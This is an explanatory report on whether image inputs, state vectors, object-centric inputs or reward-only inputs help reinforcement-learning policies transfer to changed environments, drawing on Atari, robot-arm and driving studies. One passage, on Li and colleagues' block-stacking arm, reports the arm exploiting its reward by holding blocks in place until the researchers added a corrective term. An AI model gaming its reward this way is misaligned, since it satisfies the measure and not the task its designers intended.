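# Do Image Observations Let Reinforcement-Learning Policies Transfer Across Environments?

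## What does it mean for a learned policy to transfer, and what can it take as input?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Today that rule is nearly always a neural network. A policy *transfers* if it still works in an environment it wasn't trained in.

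An engineer can give a policy a *state vector*, a fixed list of numbers that describes the situation, such as the positions and speeds of the objects on a table, or an *image observation*, the pixels from a camera or from a simulator's drawing of the scene. Images seem more portable because a camera produces the same kind of picture in any kitchen, while the length of a state vector depends on the number of objects. Some researchers also argue that a limited view transfers better because it leaves out *global information*, meaning facts about the whole scene or a fixed frame of reference, such as a full map or absolute coordinates. Both arguments depend on how the new environment differs from the old one.

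### States, observations and rewards

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts:

- a set of *states* s, each of which holds everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- a set of *actions* a;
- the *dynamics* P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
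- the *reward* R(s, a), a number that scores the action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes late rewards count for less than early ones.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

In this plain version the policy receives the state itself, which rarely happens in practice. The partially observable version therefore adds an *observation function*:

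o = O(s)

The state s is now *latent*. It still determines what happens next, but the policy receives only the observation o, so we write it as π(a | o). If O returns the state unchanged, the problem is fully observable again.

Leaving information out of a policy's input can help or hurt transfer, because it can make different states give the same observation. Suppose O(s₁) = O(s₂). A policy without memory must then behave identically in both states. If the same action is right in both, whatever the policy learned in s₁ carries over to s₂ without further training. If the right actions differ, the policy must get at least one of them wrong.

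### One scene, two inputs

In the Farama Foundation's *Push* environment, a standard simulated task, a robot hand has to push a block across a table to a target. The policy receives 25 numbers describing the scene. Three give the hand's position in global coordinates, three give the block's position, and three give the block's position relative to the hand. The other sixteen cover the block's rotation, the displacement of the two fingers, and various speeds. The policy also receives the target position as three separate numbers. It outputs four numbers. Three set a small displacement of the hand in each direction, and the fourth is a finger command that this task does not use. By default, the reward is 0 while the block is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 at every other step.

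The list is partly redundant, since the relative position is the block's coordinates minus the hand's. But a network can come to depend on either the absolute or the relative positions, which are affected differently by changes in the environment. For example, moving the robot and its table one metre across the room changes all the absolute coordinates but not the relative ones.

If a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels replaces the list, the input becomes 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers, each the brightness of one colour at one point. None of them is the position of the block, so the network has to learn to work it out. Sliding the block a centimetre along one axis and letting it come to rest changes exactly two of the 25 numbers in the list, but it changes a whole patch of pixels in the image. Painting the block green doesn't change the list at all. Switching on a lamp might change most of the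 21,168 numbers in the image.

Published comparisons are seldom this clean. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms, mostly by imitation, on tasks that include lifting a cube. Their state-vector policy received ten numbers about the cube and nine of *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own hand position and fingers. Their image policy replaced the ten cube numbers with two camera views but kept the other nine, so it still received the exact coordinates of its hand. *RoboFFT* (2026), which fine-tunes an imitation-trained policy with reinforcement learning, uses nearly the same inputs, either 19 numbers or one 96 by 96 image plus nine numbers. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline reinforcement-learning method (it learns from recorded data), drops proprioception on the same task and uses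 only two 84 by 84 views. These are all called image policies, but they may not transfer equally well.

### Rendered images, raw images and what they miss

A *rendered* image is one that a simulator or game draws from its own latent state. A *raw* image comes from a camera and includes any shadows, sensor noise and stray cables in the scene. Mandlekar and colleagues used both. Their simulator rendered most scenes directly at 84 by 84 pixels. Their real cameras produced 640 by 480 images, which the researchers cropped to a square and, for most tasks, shrank to 120 by 120. Rendering suits controlled experiments because the researcher can recolour the table or move the camera without changing the physics. However, good transfer between two rendered scenes is weak evidence about transfer between raw ones.

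An image usually shows only part of the latent state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, note that 128 bytes of memory fully describe the state of an Atari game, but the player sees only the screen. A single screen of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual remedy is to stack several recent frames into one observation. With four frames, Hausknecht and Stone found no partially observable games among the 49 in an earlier study. *STORI* (2025), a taxonomy of environments, still classes the default Atari setting as partially observed because the screen only approximates the true state. For simulated walking robots, Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, stacked three frames so that their reinforcement-learning agent could infer velocity and acceleration.

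Stacking frames helps less in a three-dimensional scene. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) lists four ways a first-person view loses information: the camera covers only what lies ahead, walls hide what is behind them, perspective flattens the geometry, and pixels don't show speed. A few extra frames recover the speeds but do little to reveal a block that has been behind the gripper the whole time.

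State vectors can be partial too. The 25 numbers for the pushing task leave out the weight of the block and the friction of the table. This doesn't matter as long as neither varies, because the policy adapts to their fixed values during training. But the policy can perform worse on a table with different friction.

### Measuring transfer

To talk about many environments at once, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a *context* c to the state. The context stays fixed within an episode and settles things like the layout, the colours or the friction. Training uses one set of contexts and testing another. In Procgen, a suite of simple video games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 generated levels of a game and test on the full range of levels. The *generalisation gap* is the difference in average return:

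gap(π) = average return of π in the training contexts − average return of π in the test contexts

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) had used much the same formula in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, with random starting conditions in place of contexts. They also distinguished between new starting conditions in the same simulator and changes to the simulator's settings. Only the latter count as transfer in the stricter sense.

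A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example, reworking published results for image policies trained with reinforcement learning to drive in a simulator. Under the hardest change of weather and lighting, DrQ's return dropped from about 38 to 23, while SRM's dropped from about 92 to 45. DrQ has a much smaller gap, but SRM's return after the change is still nearly twice as high. A sensible comparison therefore reports the test score along with the gap.

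These are *zero-shot* results, meaning the policy gets no further training in the new environment. A policy with memory may still adjust within a single episode, which Kirk and colleagues allow. *Fine-tuning* continues training after the change, and it can remove a failure that a zero-shot test would show. In one experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning agent crossed a grid while observing only the cells around it. When they shifted its view by one cell in each direction, its success rate fell from 96 per cent to a low of 17 per cent, then rose to 61 per cent after 150 more episodes of learning.

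The training method matters as well. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, from *imitation learning*, which learns from an expert's demonstrations. Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from imitation, partly because the tasks were too hard for reinforcement learning. Mandlekar and colleagues wanted machine-generated data for all five of their simulated tasks, but their reinforcement-learning algorithm could solve only the two easiest. An imitator trains only on situations its demonstrators got into, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent encounters many others, so an imitator's failure in a new scene may be due more to narrow demonstrations than to whether its input was pixels or numbers.

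### Five ways a new environment can differ

Wibowo and colleagues give the formal version of what can change. They split one step of interaction into a product of probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A distribution shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. They are, in order, the initial state (p(s) at the start of an episode), the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the reward. The implementation factor includes rounding the network's outputs to save computation, for example, which is unrelated to images. Sorting changes by what a person at the table would notice is more convenient for studying transfer.

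| Change | Example with the pushing task | Mechanism that shifts | What the choice of input could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A green block, a moving lamp, a new camera angle | Initial state, dynamics or observation mechanism | A great deal: a state vector can omit appearance altogether |
| Layout | The block starts in a different place | Initial state | A great deal: relative positions can make new layouts resemble old ones |
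| Dynamics | A heavier block, a slippery table | Dynamics | Something: speeds or several frames can reveal the change |
| Task | Lift the block instead of pushing it | Reward | Little, unless the input also states the goal |
| Body or actions | A different arm, or two arms | Dynamics and initial state; a new set of actions lies outside the scheme | Little: the input cannot alter what the outputs mean |

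The first row has three entries under "mechanism" because the mechanism depends on what one counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues include the table's colour in the state, so a repainted table is a new initial state, a lamp that moves during the episode is part of the dynamics, and only a change to the camera affects p(o | s). Kirk and colleagues assign visual variation in general to the observation function. Either classification works, and under both the change is an *appearance shift* because the block responds to a push exactly as before.

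Appearance is also where the two inputs differ most. If O returns only positions, angles and speeds, repainting the block leaves o unchanged, so the policy cannot react to the paint. An image policy has to learn to ignore the paint, and may instead rely on it as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right action only in training. But the state vector is unaffected partly because simulators provide exact positions. On a real table, somebody has to measure where the block is, often with a camera, and the measurement errors end up in the input. These errors can greatly reduce performance. In a benchmark result that Wibowo and colleagues cite, a simulated running robot trained by reinforcement learning on a state vector earned a return of 5,751, but only 901 with modest random noise on its observations.

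Observations that stay the same when the layout changes help a policy transfer, because the policy responds to them in the same way. If a block is ten centimetres to the left of the hand, its position relative to the hand is the same anywhere on the table, and a camera on the wrist gives much the same picture. But neither includes the edge of the table, which matters if the block is about to fall off.

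A policy's input cannot change the physics of its environment. On a slippery table, the input can at best show the block sliding further than usual, and the policy can use that only if its training included different kinds of tables. Matching images do not guarantee transfer either. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and its camera shows its true position. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows the agent on the left in 70 per cent of starts in both cases, so the change cannot be seen until the agent moves.

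A policy needs to be told the goal of a new task. The pushing environment gives the target as three numbers, so a new target under the same rule is closer to a change of layout than to a new task. If the rule changes from pushing to lifting, neither the 25 numbers nor the picture shows the change.

Transferring a policy to a different robot body is harder still. Wibowo and colleagues report tests of image policies that were trained by reinforcement learning on one robot arm and then run on two other arm models. Although the controller kept the command format the same, all seven methods lost roughly 75 to 84 per cent of their return. Sometimes the command format differs too. In the tasks of Mandlekar and colleagues, one arm takes seven numbers per command and a pair of arms takes fourteen, so a network with seven outputs cannot control the pair, whatever its input.

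A policy's success under one kind of change also predicts little about its success under another. Wibowo and colleagues compared two image-based reinforcement-learning methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Under the strongest recolouring, PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its success rate and SGQN lost 64 per cent. Under the largest change of camera view, PIE-G lost 81 per cent and SGQN lost 43 per cent.

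## What does an image input save the designer, and what still has to be designed?

The case for images is strongest when the number of objects changes. *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. Each block was described by 18 numbers, three each for its position, orientation, position relative to the gripper, velocity, angular velocity and goal position. Excluding the gripper's own readings, three blocks need 54 numbers and five blocks need 90.

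An ordinary network cannot take both lists. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with one column for each number, so a matrix with 54 columns has none for the other 36 numbers. The meaning of a position in the list also depends on the number of blocks. If the blocks come first and the goals after them, the 46th number is a coordinate of the first goal when there are three blocks, but of the fourth block when there are five.

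An engineer can get around the length problem by reserving room for five blocks and filling the unused places with zeros. But if training only includes three blocks, the weights attached to the unused places never change, because standard training adjusts each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, which here is always zero. When a fourth block appears, its coordinates pass through weights that still have their random starting values. The network also has to learn that all 120 ways of ordering five blocks in the list describe the same scene.

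An 84 by 84 colour image is the same size whether it shows three blocks, five or none. The designer doesn't have to extend the input for more blocks, put the blocks in order, or decide in advance whether colour matters. A second image showing the blocks in their goal positions can replace the list of goals.

### One network design for 49 games

The best-known demonstration of this saving is DQN (deep Q-network), a reinforcement-learning system. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) describes its use on 49 Atari games. Using state vectors, the designers would have had to write a different list for each game, with entries for two paddles and a ball in Pong and for dozens of aliens in Space Invaders. DQN instead received four recent screens of the game it was playing, each converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network used these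 screens to estimate the return of each available joystick action, and the agent nearly always took the action with the highest estimate.

Atari games score on very different scales, so the researchers converted each result to one where random play gets 0 and a professional games tester gets 100:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN used the same learning settings on all 49 Atari games and reached more than 75% of the human score on 29 of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called it a "general purpose learning agent".

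That description fits the design and the learning procedure, but not the policies. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, for 50 million frames, so the network that played Pong had no training on Breakout. Even the size of the last layer differed, because it had one output for each valid action and games had between 4 and 18 valid actions. DQN showed that researchers can reuse one design on many games, but it did not show whether a learned policy can move from one game to another.

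### Bringing two tasks into one format

The introduction to *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan et al., 2024), which presents a theory of appearance shifts, suggests that images could also speed up the development of large models for control, beyond letting designers reuse designs. Pre-processing easily aligns images from different tasks, so the designer only has to align the action spaces. With state vectors, the designer has to align both the observations and the action spaces.

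Lyu and colleagues are right about the format. Cropping and resizing can turn any camera's picture into 84 by 84 pixels, and no comparable operation turns 54 numbers into 90. But the content may still not match. The middle pixel might show bare table in an overhead camera's image and a block in a wrist camera's image, even when both images are the same size. They offer the point as motivation and don't test it.

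An earlier experiment came closer to a test. In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Gupta, Devin and colleagues tried to transfer what a simulated three-link arm had learned to a four-link arm. The arms' joint angles and speeds form lists of different lengths, so the researchers had to train a separate encoder for each arm to turn its list into shared features. With images, they used one encoder for both arms because the pictures had the same size and type. It output the image coordinates of a few points, ideally on parts that the two arms had in common.

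Both arms first learned an easy task, reaching for a point. The researchers paired the images that the two arms produced at the same time step and trained the encoder to give paired images similar features. They also trained decoders to reconstruct the inputs from the features, so that the encoder could not simply give every input the same features. The three-link arm then demonstrated a harder task, pushing a block to a target. The four-link arm learned this task by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping its features close to those of the three-link arm at the same time step. Without the extra reward, its success rate never rose above 7.1 per cent in 75 rounds of training.

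Features from the three-link arm guided the training of a new policy for the four-link arm, but the original policy did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues consider direct transfer between such different bodies typically impossible. Transferring features also worked without images. Using joint angles and speeds with two encoders, the four-link arm learned to press a button almost perfectly in seven rounds, compared with no successes in 75 rounds without transfer. With images, the researchers needed only one encoder, but they still needed an easier task that both arms had already learned.

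### What the engineer still chooses

Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, trained a simulated arm to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. Although their policy's input came entirely from pixels, a system like theirs leaves the engineer with many decisions:

- Where to put the cameras, and how many to use. Haramati and colleagues used fixed front and side views, and found several views crucial for learning from a reasonable amount of experience.
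- How to crop the picture. A tight crop makes the cubes larger but can cut off the target.
- What resolution to use. If 84 pixels span a metre of table, each pixel covers about 1.2 centimetres and a 5-centimetre block is only four pixels wide.
- How many frames to stack.
- What the policy's outputs mean. In the cube-pushing task they were three displacements of the hand, so the policy had no way to close a gripper.
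- What to reward.

The reward often depends on the same numbers that the image was supposed to replace. In their main experiments, Haramati and colleagues based the reward on the average distance between each cube and its goal, which the simulator computed from exact positions. They also devised a reward that used only images, but it gave worse results, and they warn that reward design could make training on real robots harder. Rewards are easier to design for Atari games because the games keep score. Even so, Mnih and colleagues capped every reward at 1 and every penalty at −1 so that the same learning settings would suit all the games.

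A reward can also fail for reasons unrelated to the input. Li and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for each block within 5 centimetres of its goal. The arm learned to keep holding the top two blocks in place, so they added a term that encouraged it to move its hand away from the finished tower.

### Running in a new environment without working there

An image policy will produce actions in almost any new scene because the image keeps the same dimensions, but those actions may be useless. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They then changed only the picture, in four ways, and ran the policy without further training.

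| Change to the picture | Score before | Score after | Score after translating the images back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle | 302 | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves now and then | 302 | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 302 | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 302 | 0 | 338 |

For the last column, a separate network redrew each altered frame in the style of the original game. Gamrian and Goldberg trained this network on unpaired images from both versions and did not change the policy's weights. The recovery shows that the policy could still play Breakout and that the unfamiliar pixels had caused the failure.

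Continuing to train the policy on the altered game took at least as long as starting from scratch. With the rectangle, new networks reliably scored over 300, while the pretrained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time. In Road Fighter, a driving game, a policy trained on the first level scored zero on every later level that Gamrian and Goldberg tried.

Transfer between similar-looking games doesn't always fail this badly. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) studies the game variations included in many Atari titles and reports that zero-shot transfer between them can be significant but varies widely. Variations that combine several modifications were particularly difficult. These modifications can change more than the picture, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the policy misread the image.

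### Sets and graphs of objects

Images are not the only way to handle a varying number of blocks. An engineer can keep the 15 numbers per block and change the network so that it accepts a set of blocks instead of one long list. Li and colleagues did this with a *graph neural network*, which treats each block as a node and passes messages between nodes. If vᵢ is the description of block i, one round of messages works as follows:

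qᵢ = φ_q(vᵢ), kⱼ = φ_k(vⱼ), mⱼ = φ_m(vⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( uᵀ tanh(qᵢ + kⱼ) )

vᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼ

The three functions φ are small learned networks, shared by all blocks, that produce a query q, a key k and a message m for each block. The learned vector u helps turn each query and key into a weight wᵢⱼ, which determines how much block j influences the new description of block i. The softmax makes the weights for each block add up to 1. After three rounds, the network pools all the descriptions into one list of fixed length and computes the action from it. Two extra blocks add terms to the sum but need no new learned parameters, and the order of the blocks doesn't matter.

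With this network and reinforcement learning alone, the arm stacked six blocks in 75 per cent of attempts. An ordinary network failed, and so did the graph network when it started with six blocks or with a random number from one to six. The graph network succeeded only when Li and colleagues added one block each time the arm mastered a tower.

*Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a graph encoding of blocks and a robot hand as making the network "invariant to the number of objects". This means the network can accept any number of objects, but its performance can still vary with that number. In tests by Li and colleagues, a policy trained on towers of N blocks could build towers of N + 1 without further training, but success dropped sharply beyond that. They suspect that taller towers are harder to keep steady, a problem that changing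 the input would not fix. Training on more blocks didn't always help. A policy trained on four-block towers built pyramids of five and six blocks better than one trained on six-block towers, perhaps because the six-block policy had specialised in stacking straight up.

Someone also has to supply the objects' properties. Li and colleagues took them from the simulator. *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which trained its policies by imitation, used a depth camera and printed tags to get them for real blocks.

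Haramati and colleagues got the objects from ordinary images instead. Their pretrained model breaks each image into a set of *particles*, each with a position, a size, a depth, a transparency and a learned description of its appearance. A transformer, a network that also uses attention weights, then combines the particles from all the cameras. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning with three cubes, and it ran on up to six with some loss of performance. But the particle model had been trained on scenes with six cubes, so only the policy was tested with more cubes than it was trained on.

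Their results also show that the fixed shape of an image guarantees little by itself. A more conventional image policy, which compressed each picture into a single list of features, learned to push one cube but couldn't learn with more than one. With three cubes, the particle policy did better than an ordinary network that received exact coordinates. The transformer still did better with exact coordinates than with images, succeeding 96 per cent of the time compared with 71 per cent when the goals lay side by side.

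Haramati and colleagues support their choice of network with a theorem. It concerns the Q-function, which gives the expected return of an action, and assumes that the best Q-function is an average over objects with attention weights like the network's own. Suppose that, for up to M objects, the learned Q-function is within ε of the best one and its attention weights are within δ. With k extra objects, where k is at most M − 1, the error is then at most

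3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ)

The bound grows only linearly with k, and the measured return also fell roughly linearly as cubes were added. But the guarantee is modest. With training on three cubes, it covers four and five cubes but not six. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). At five cubes, the bound is below that limit only if δ is less than 1/17, or about 0.06.

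In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of networks that read every object. Among published methods that learn the robot's movements themselves, they found no success rate above 75 per cent with six objects or 36 per cent with eight. When they trained the transformer of Haramati and colleagues on a stacking task of their own, it succeeded with one cube 53 per cent of the time and never succeeded with two. They didn't isolate the cause, and more training might have changed the result.

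Their alternative starts with a policy that can already place a single cube, keeps its weights fixed, and trains two new policies with reinforcement learning. The first picks the next cube, and the old policy receives a scene containing only that cube. The second adjusts the old policy's inputs and outputs to avoid the neighbouring cubes. It scores each neighbour on several measures and keeps only the lowest score on each measure, so the summary has the same length however many cubes are in the scene.

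After training on at most seven cubes, this system controlled a simulated gantry robot that completed at least 92 per cent of stacking tasks with up to twenty cubes, and 48 per cent with thirty. A simulated arm with a gripper completed only 75 per cent with six cubes and 37 per cent with ten, probably because its bulky body knocked cubes out of place. The method also needs a goal position for every object and a way to track it. On a real arm, Mattes and colleagues used four calibrated cameras and printed tags, and the arm placed all five cubes in eight of ten runs.

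### Rewards and past actions as the only input

*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the scene from the input, giving the policy only its past rewards and actions. For example, an agent on a line might receive more reward as it nears a target. If a step to the right raises the reward, the target is probably to the right. In two dimensions the agent needs at least two exploratory moves before it can work out where it is, so the policy includes a memory that accumulates evidence over time.

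Recolouring the scene or replacing the camera cannot affect such a policy, provided the rewards, actions and dynamics stay the same. Byrd and colleagues trained a policy on a car-racing game seen from above. Without further training, it could also drive in a three-dimensional version of the game and control a simulated mobile robot in scans of two real buildings.

However, the reward-only policies performed worse than the state-vector policy. They achieved 95 per cent of its performance at moving a point to a target, 70 per cent at car racing and 66 per cent at balancing a pole. The loss grows with the number of dimensions, because a single reward carries little information about a complicated state. In a one-dimensional version of the point task, the reward-only policy earned 99 per cent of the maximum reward, but in six dimensions it earned only 57 per cent. The state-vector policy stayed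 at 99 per cent or above throughout.

Training still requires observations. Byrd and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with imitation of an expert that could observe the environment. The reward must also be informative at nearly every step and available after deployment. The racing game's original reward was too sparse, so they replaced it with one based on the car's heading and its distance from the next waypoint. In the scanned buildings, the same formula required the robot's position relative to a recorded route. The engineer had to measure that position even though the policy never received it directly.

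Byrd and colleagues also tried estimating the reward from images in the pole-balancing task. They collected 100,000 samples from the image version and trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the full state. The reward-only policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, down from 836 with true ones. The state-vector policy fell from 915 with true states to 189 with estimated ones, about the same as random play. Estimating one number was evidently much easier than estimating five, but the estimator first had to learn from images of the new environment.

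## Do image policies hold up better than state-vector policies when the environment changes?

Image policies mostly do not hold up better than state-vector policies when the environment changes. If only the colours of a game change, a policy that receives a correct state vector keeps its score, while an ordinary image policy often loses most of its score. If the objects start to behave differently, both kinds of policy can collapse, and which one does worse varies from game to game. Image policies do better in some comparisons, especially on tasks with many objects or soft tissue, but those studies measured how well the policies learned a task and did not test them in a changed environment.

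### Atari games with small changes

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for altering Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the tool overwrites bytes in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten bytes hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Changing other bytes makes the cars drive at the same speed or stop.

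Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a larger version of the tool to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. All the agents had learned the standard games by reinforcement learning, and none received further training. Many of the variations make a game easier for a person, for example by removing enemies or holding ice floes still. The researchers reasoned that an agent that had properly learned a game should do at least as well on an easier version. They measured the change in score as follows:

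change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

A is the agent's score in the original game and R is the score of random play. A′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. A change of −100 per cent means the agent does no better than random play in the variation.

In a human comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games and then a variation of it. Their scores rose on 13 of the variations. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where extra police cars chased the player, and more clearly in MsPacman, where the maze was new. The pixel agents did far worse. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations. The score of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 391 to 4 in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red, and from 301 to 9 in Frostbite when the ice stopped moving. Some visual changes did no damage, and PPO still scored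 413 in Breakout when all the bricks were painted red.

The comparison with people slightly favors the people. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice on the original, and had 15 minutes to get used to it, while the agents' weights were fixed.

Some of the "easier" games are also not easier for reinforcement learning. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys and their coconuts were removed. But PPO also scored 0 when Delfosse and colleagues trained it directly on this variation for 10 million frames. They attribute this to the agents never receiving a reward for climbing to the top during training. A zero in this game is therefore weak evidence about whether to use images or state vectors.

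Blüml, Tatai and colleagues also tested agents with object-centric inputs, such as lists of object positions or images reduced to the objects. Colour changes had very little effect on the agents that received lists, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which chooses actions with a decision tree, did best of the object-centric agents. Its performance fell by about 20 per cent overall, and by less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 variations. This result may not be due to its input alone, because it also uses a decision tree instead of a neural network. Some of the other object-centric agents also trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the pixel agents.

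### One algorithm with six inputs

A companion experiment comes closer to changing only the input. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO on 12 Atari games for 40 million frames per run, with six different inputs:

- *Pixels*: the last four screens, prepared as for DQN.
- *Object masks*: the same screens with everything outside the objects' bounding boxes blacked out.
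- *Binary masks*: the boxes filled in white, which leaves only their positions and sizes.
- *Class masks*: the boxes filled with one shade for each type of object.
- *Planes*: a separate black-and-white image for each type of object.
- *State vector*: a list of the objects' positions, sizes and other properties in the last two frames.

The first five inputs are images, so a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small patches, can process them. The last input is a list, which has no patches, so switching to it changes the network as well as the input. The table gives scores for four of the inputs before and after each change to the environment. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from three training runs.

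| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | State vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, fighters in new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still at times | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → −21 |

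In the first three rows, the state-vector scores barely changed, as expected, because state vectors leave out colour. Binary masks are images, yet policies trained on them held up almost as well. Policies trained on object masks, which remove the background but keep the objects' shading, still lost points. The weakness under recolouring therefore comes from the colour information in the images, not the image format.

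As with the driving policies DrQ and SRM, a smaller drop in Breakout did not mean a better final score. The pixel policy lost 82 per cent of its score and still finished level with the state-vector policy, which had hardly learned the game. The state-vector policy was also well behind in the original versions of Amidar and MsPacman. In the recoloured Breakout, the binary masks gave the highest score, and the state vector had little advantage over raw pixels.

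A hand-designed input can even make a change in appearance more harmful. Amidar is a maze game with roaming enemies. When the researchers redrew the enemies as pigs, the pixel policy's score barely changed (565 before, 555 after), but the score of the policy whose hand-designed input had one plane for each type of object fell from 526 to 108. A likely cause is that the pigs counted as a new type and appeared in a plane where the policy had not learned to expect enemies.

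Policies did poorly with every type of input when the cars in Freeway were stopped. The chicken only had to walk through a gap, yet no policy averaged more than 8 points, compared with over 30 in the original game. The policies had presumably learned to time their steps to moving traffic. Every input included the cars' positions, and the policies had no training on what to do when the cars stay still.

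In River Raid, the pixel policy held up best. The player flies a jet along a winding river and must avoid the banks. The designer of the masks left the banks out of the picture, which did not lower scores in the original game because the river always takes the same course and the policies could memorize it. When the researchers replaced it with a straight river, the score of the policy with binary masks fell from 8,077 to 2,705. The pixel policy, whose input still included the banks, fell only from 7,849 to 6,689.

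### Why a list of objects did not help in Pong

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the state-vector policy did worst of all. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to 21 points wins. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's height.

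Suppose, as a simplification, that a policy moves its own paddle to the height

w · y_ball + (1 − w) · y_opponent

During training, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height, so almost any w works and the reward does little to push w towards 1. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent freezes after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it. The agent's paddle then misses the ball's height by (1 − w)(y_opponent − y_ball). This error is negligible when w is near 1 but grows as w falls, so a policy with w near 0 would put the paddle in the wrong place.

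The state-vector policy's score fell from 21 to −21, meaning it lost every point. Hiding the opponent had almost the same effect. The state vector gives the ball's height and the opponent's height as single numbers, a format that makes neither easier to use than the other. Using a state vector protected the policy from changes of colour, but the vector still included the opponent's height, which was misleading, along with the ball's height, which was useful.

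The variation isn't harder to play. In an earlier test by Delfosse and colleagues, a pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 16 in the normal game to −13 in the lazy-enemy variation, but an agent trained on the variation scored 18. Human players averaged −14 in the normal game and −12 in the variation, so the first agent still scored about as well as they did after its drop.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the object masks did so well because a convolutional network favours things that are close together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen, so once the masks remove the clutter, the network learns to follow the ball. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. The pixel policy also had a convolutional network and still fell to −4. With binary masks, the confidence interval ran from −2 to 20, so the runs evidently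 differed a great deal.

The size of the effect also depends on the test settings. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found that the score of C51, another pixel-based algorithm, fell only from 21 to 18 on the lazy enemy. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues took their C51 agents from the same public collection but reported a fall from 5 to −13. Their version of the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, a setting the first study had switched off.

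### Learning a task well is not the same as transferring

Many papers that compare image and state-vector policies report only their performance in the training environment. These results still matter for choosing an input, and they are more favourable to images.

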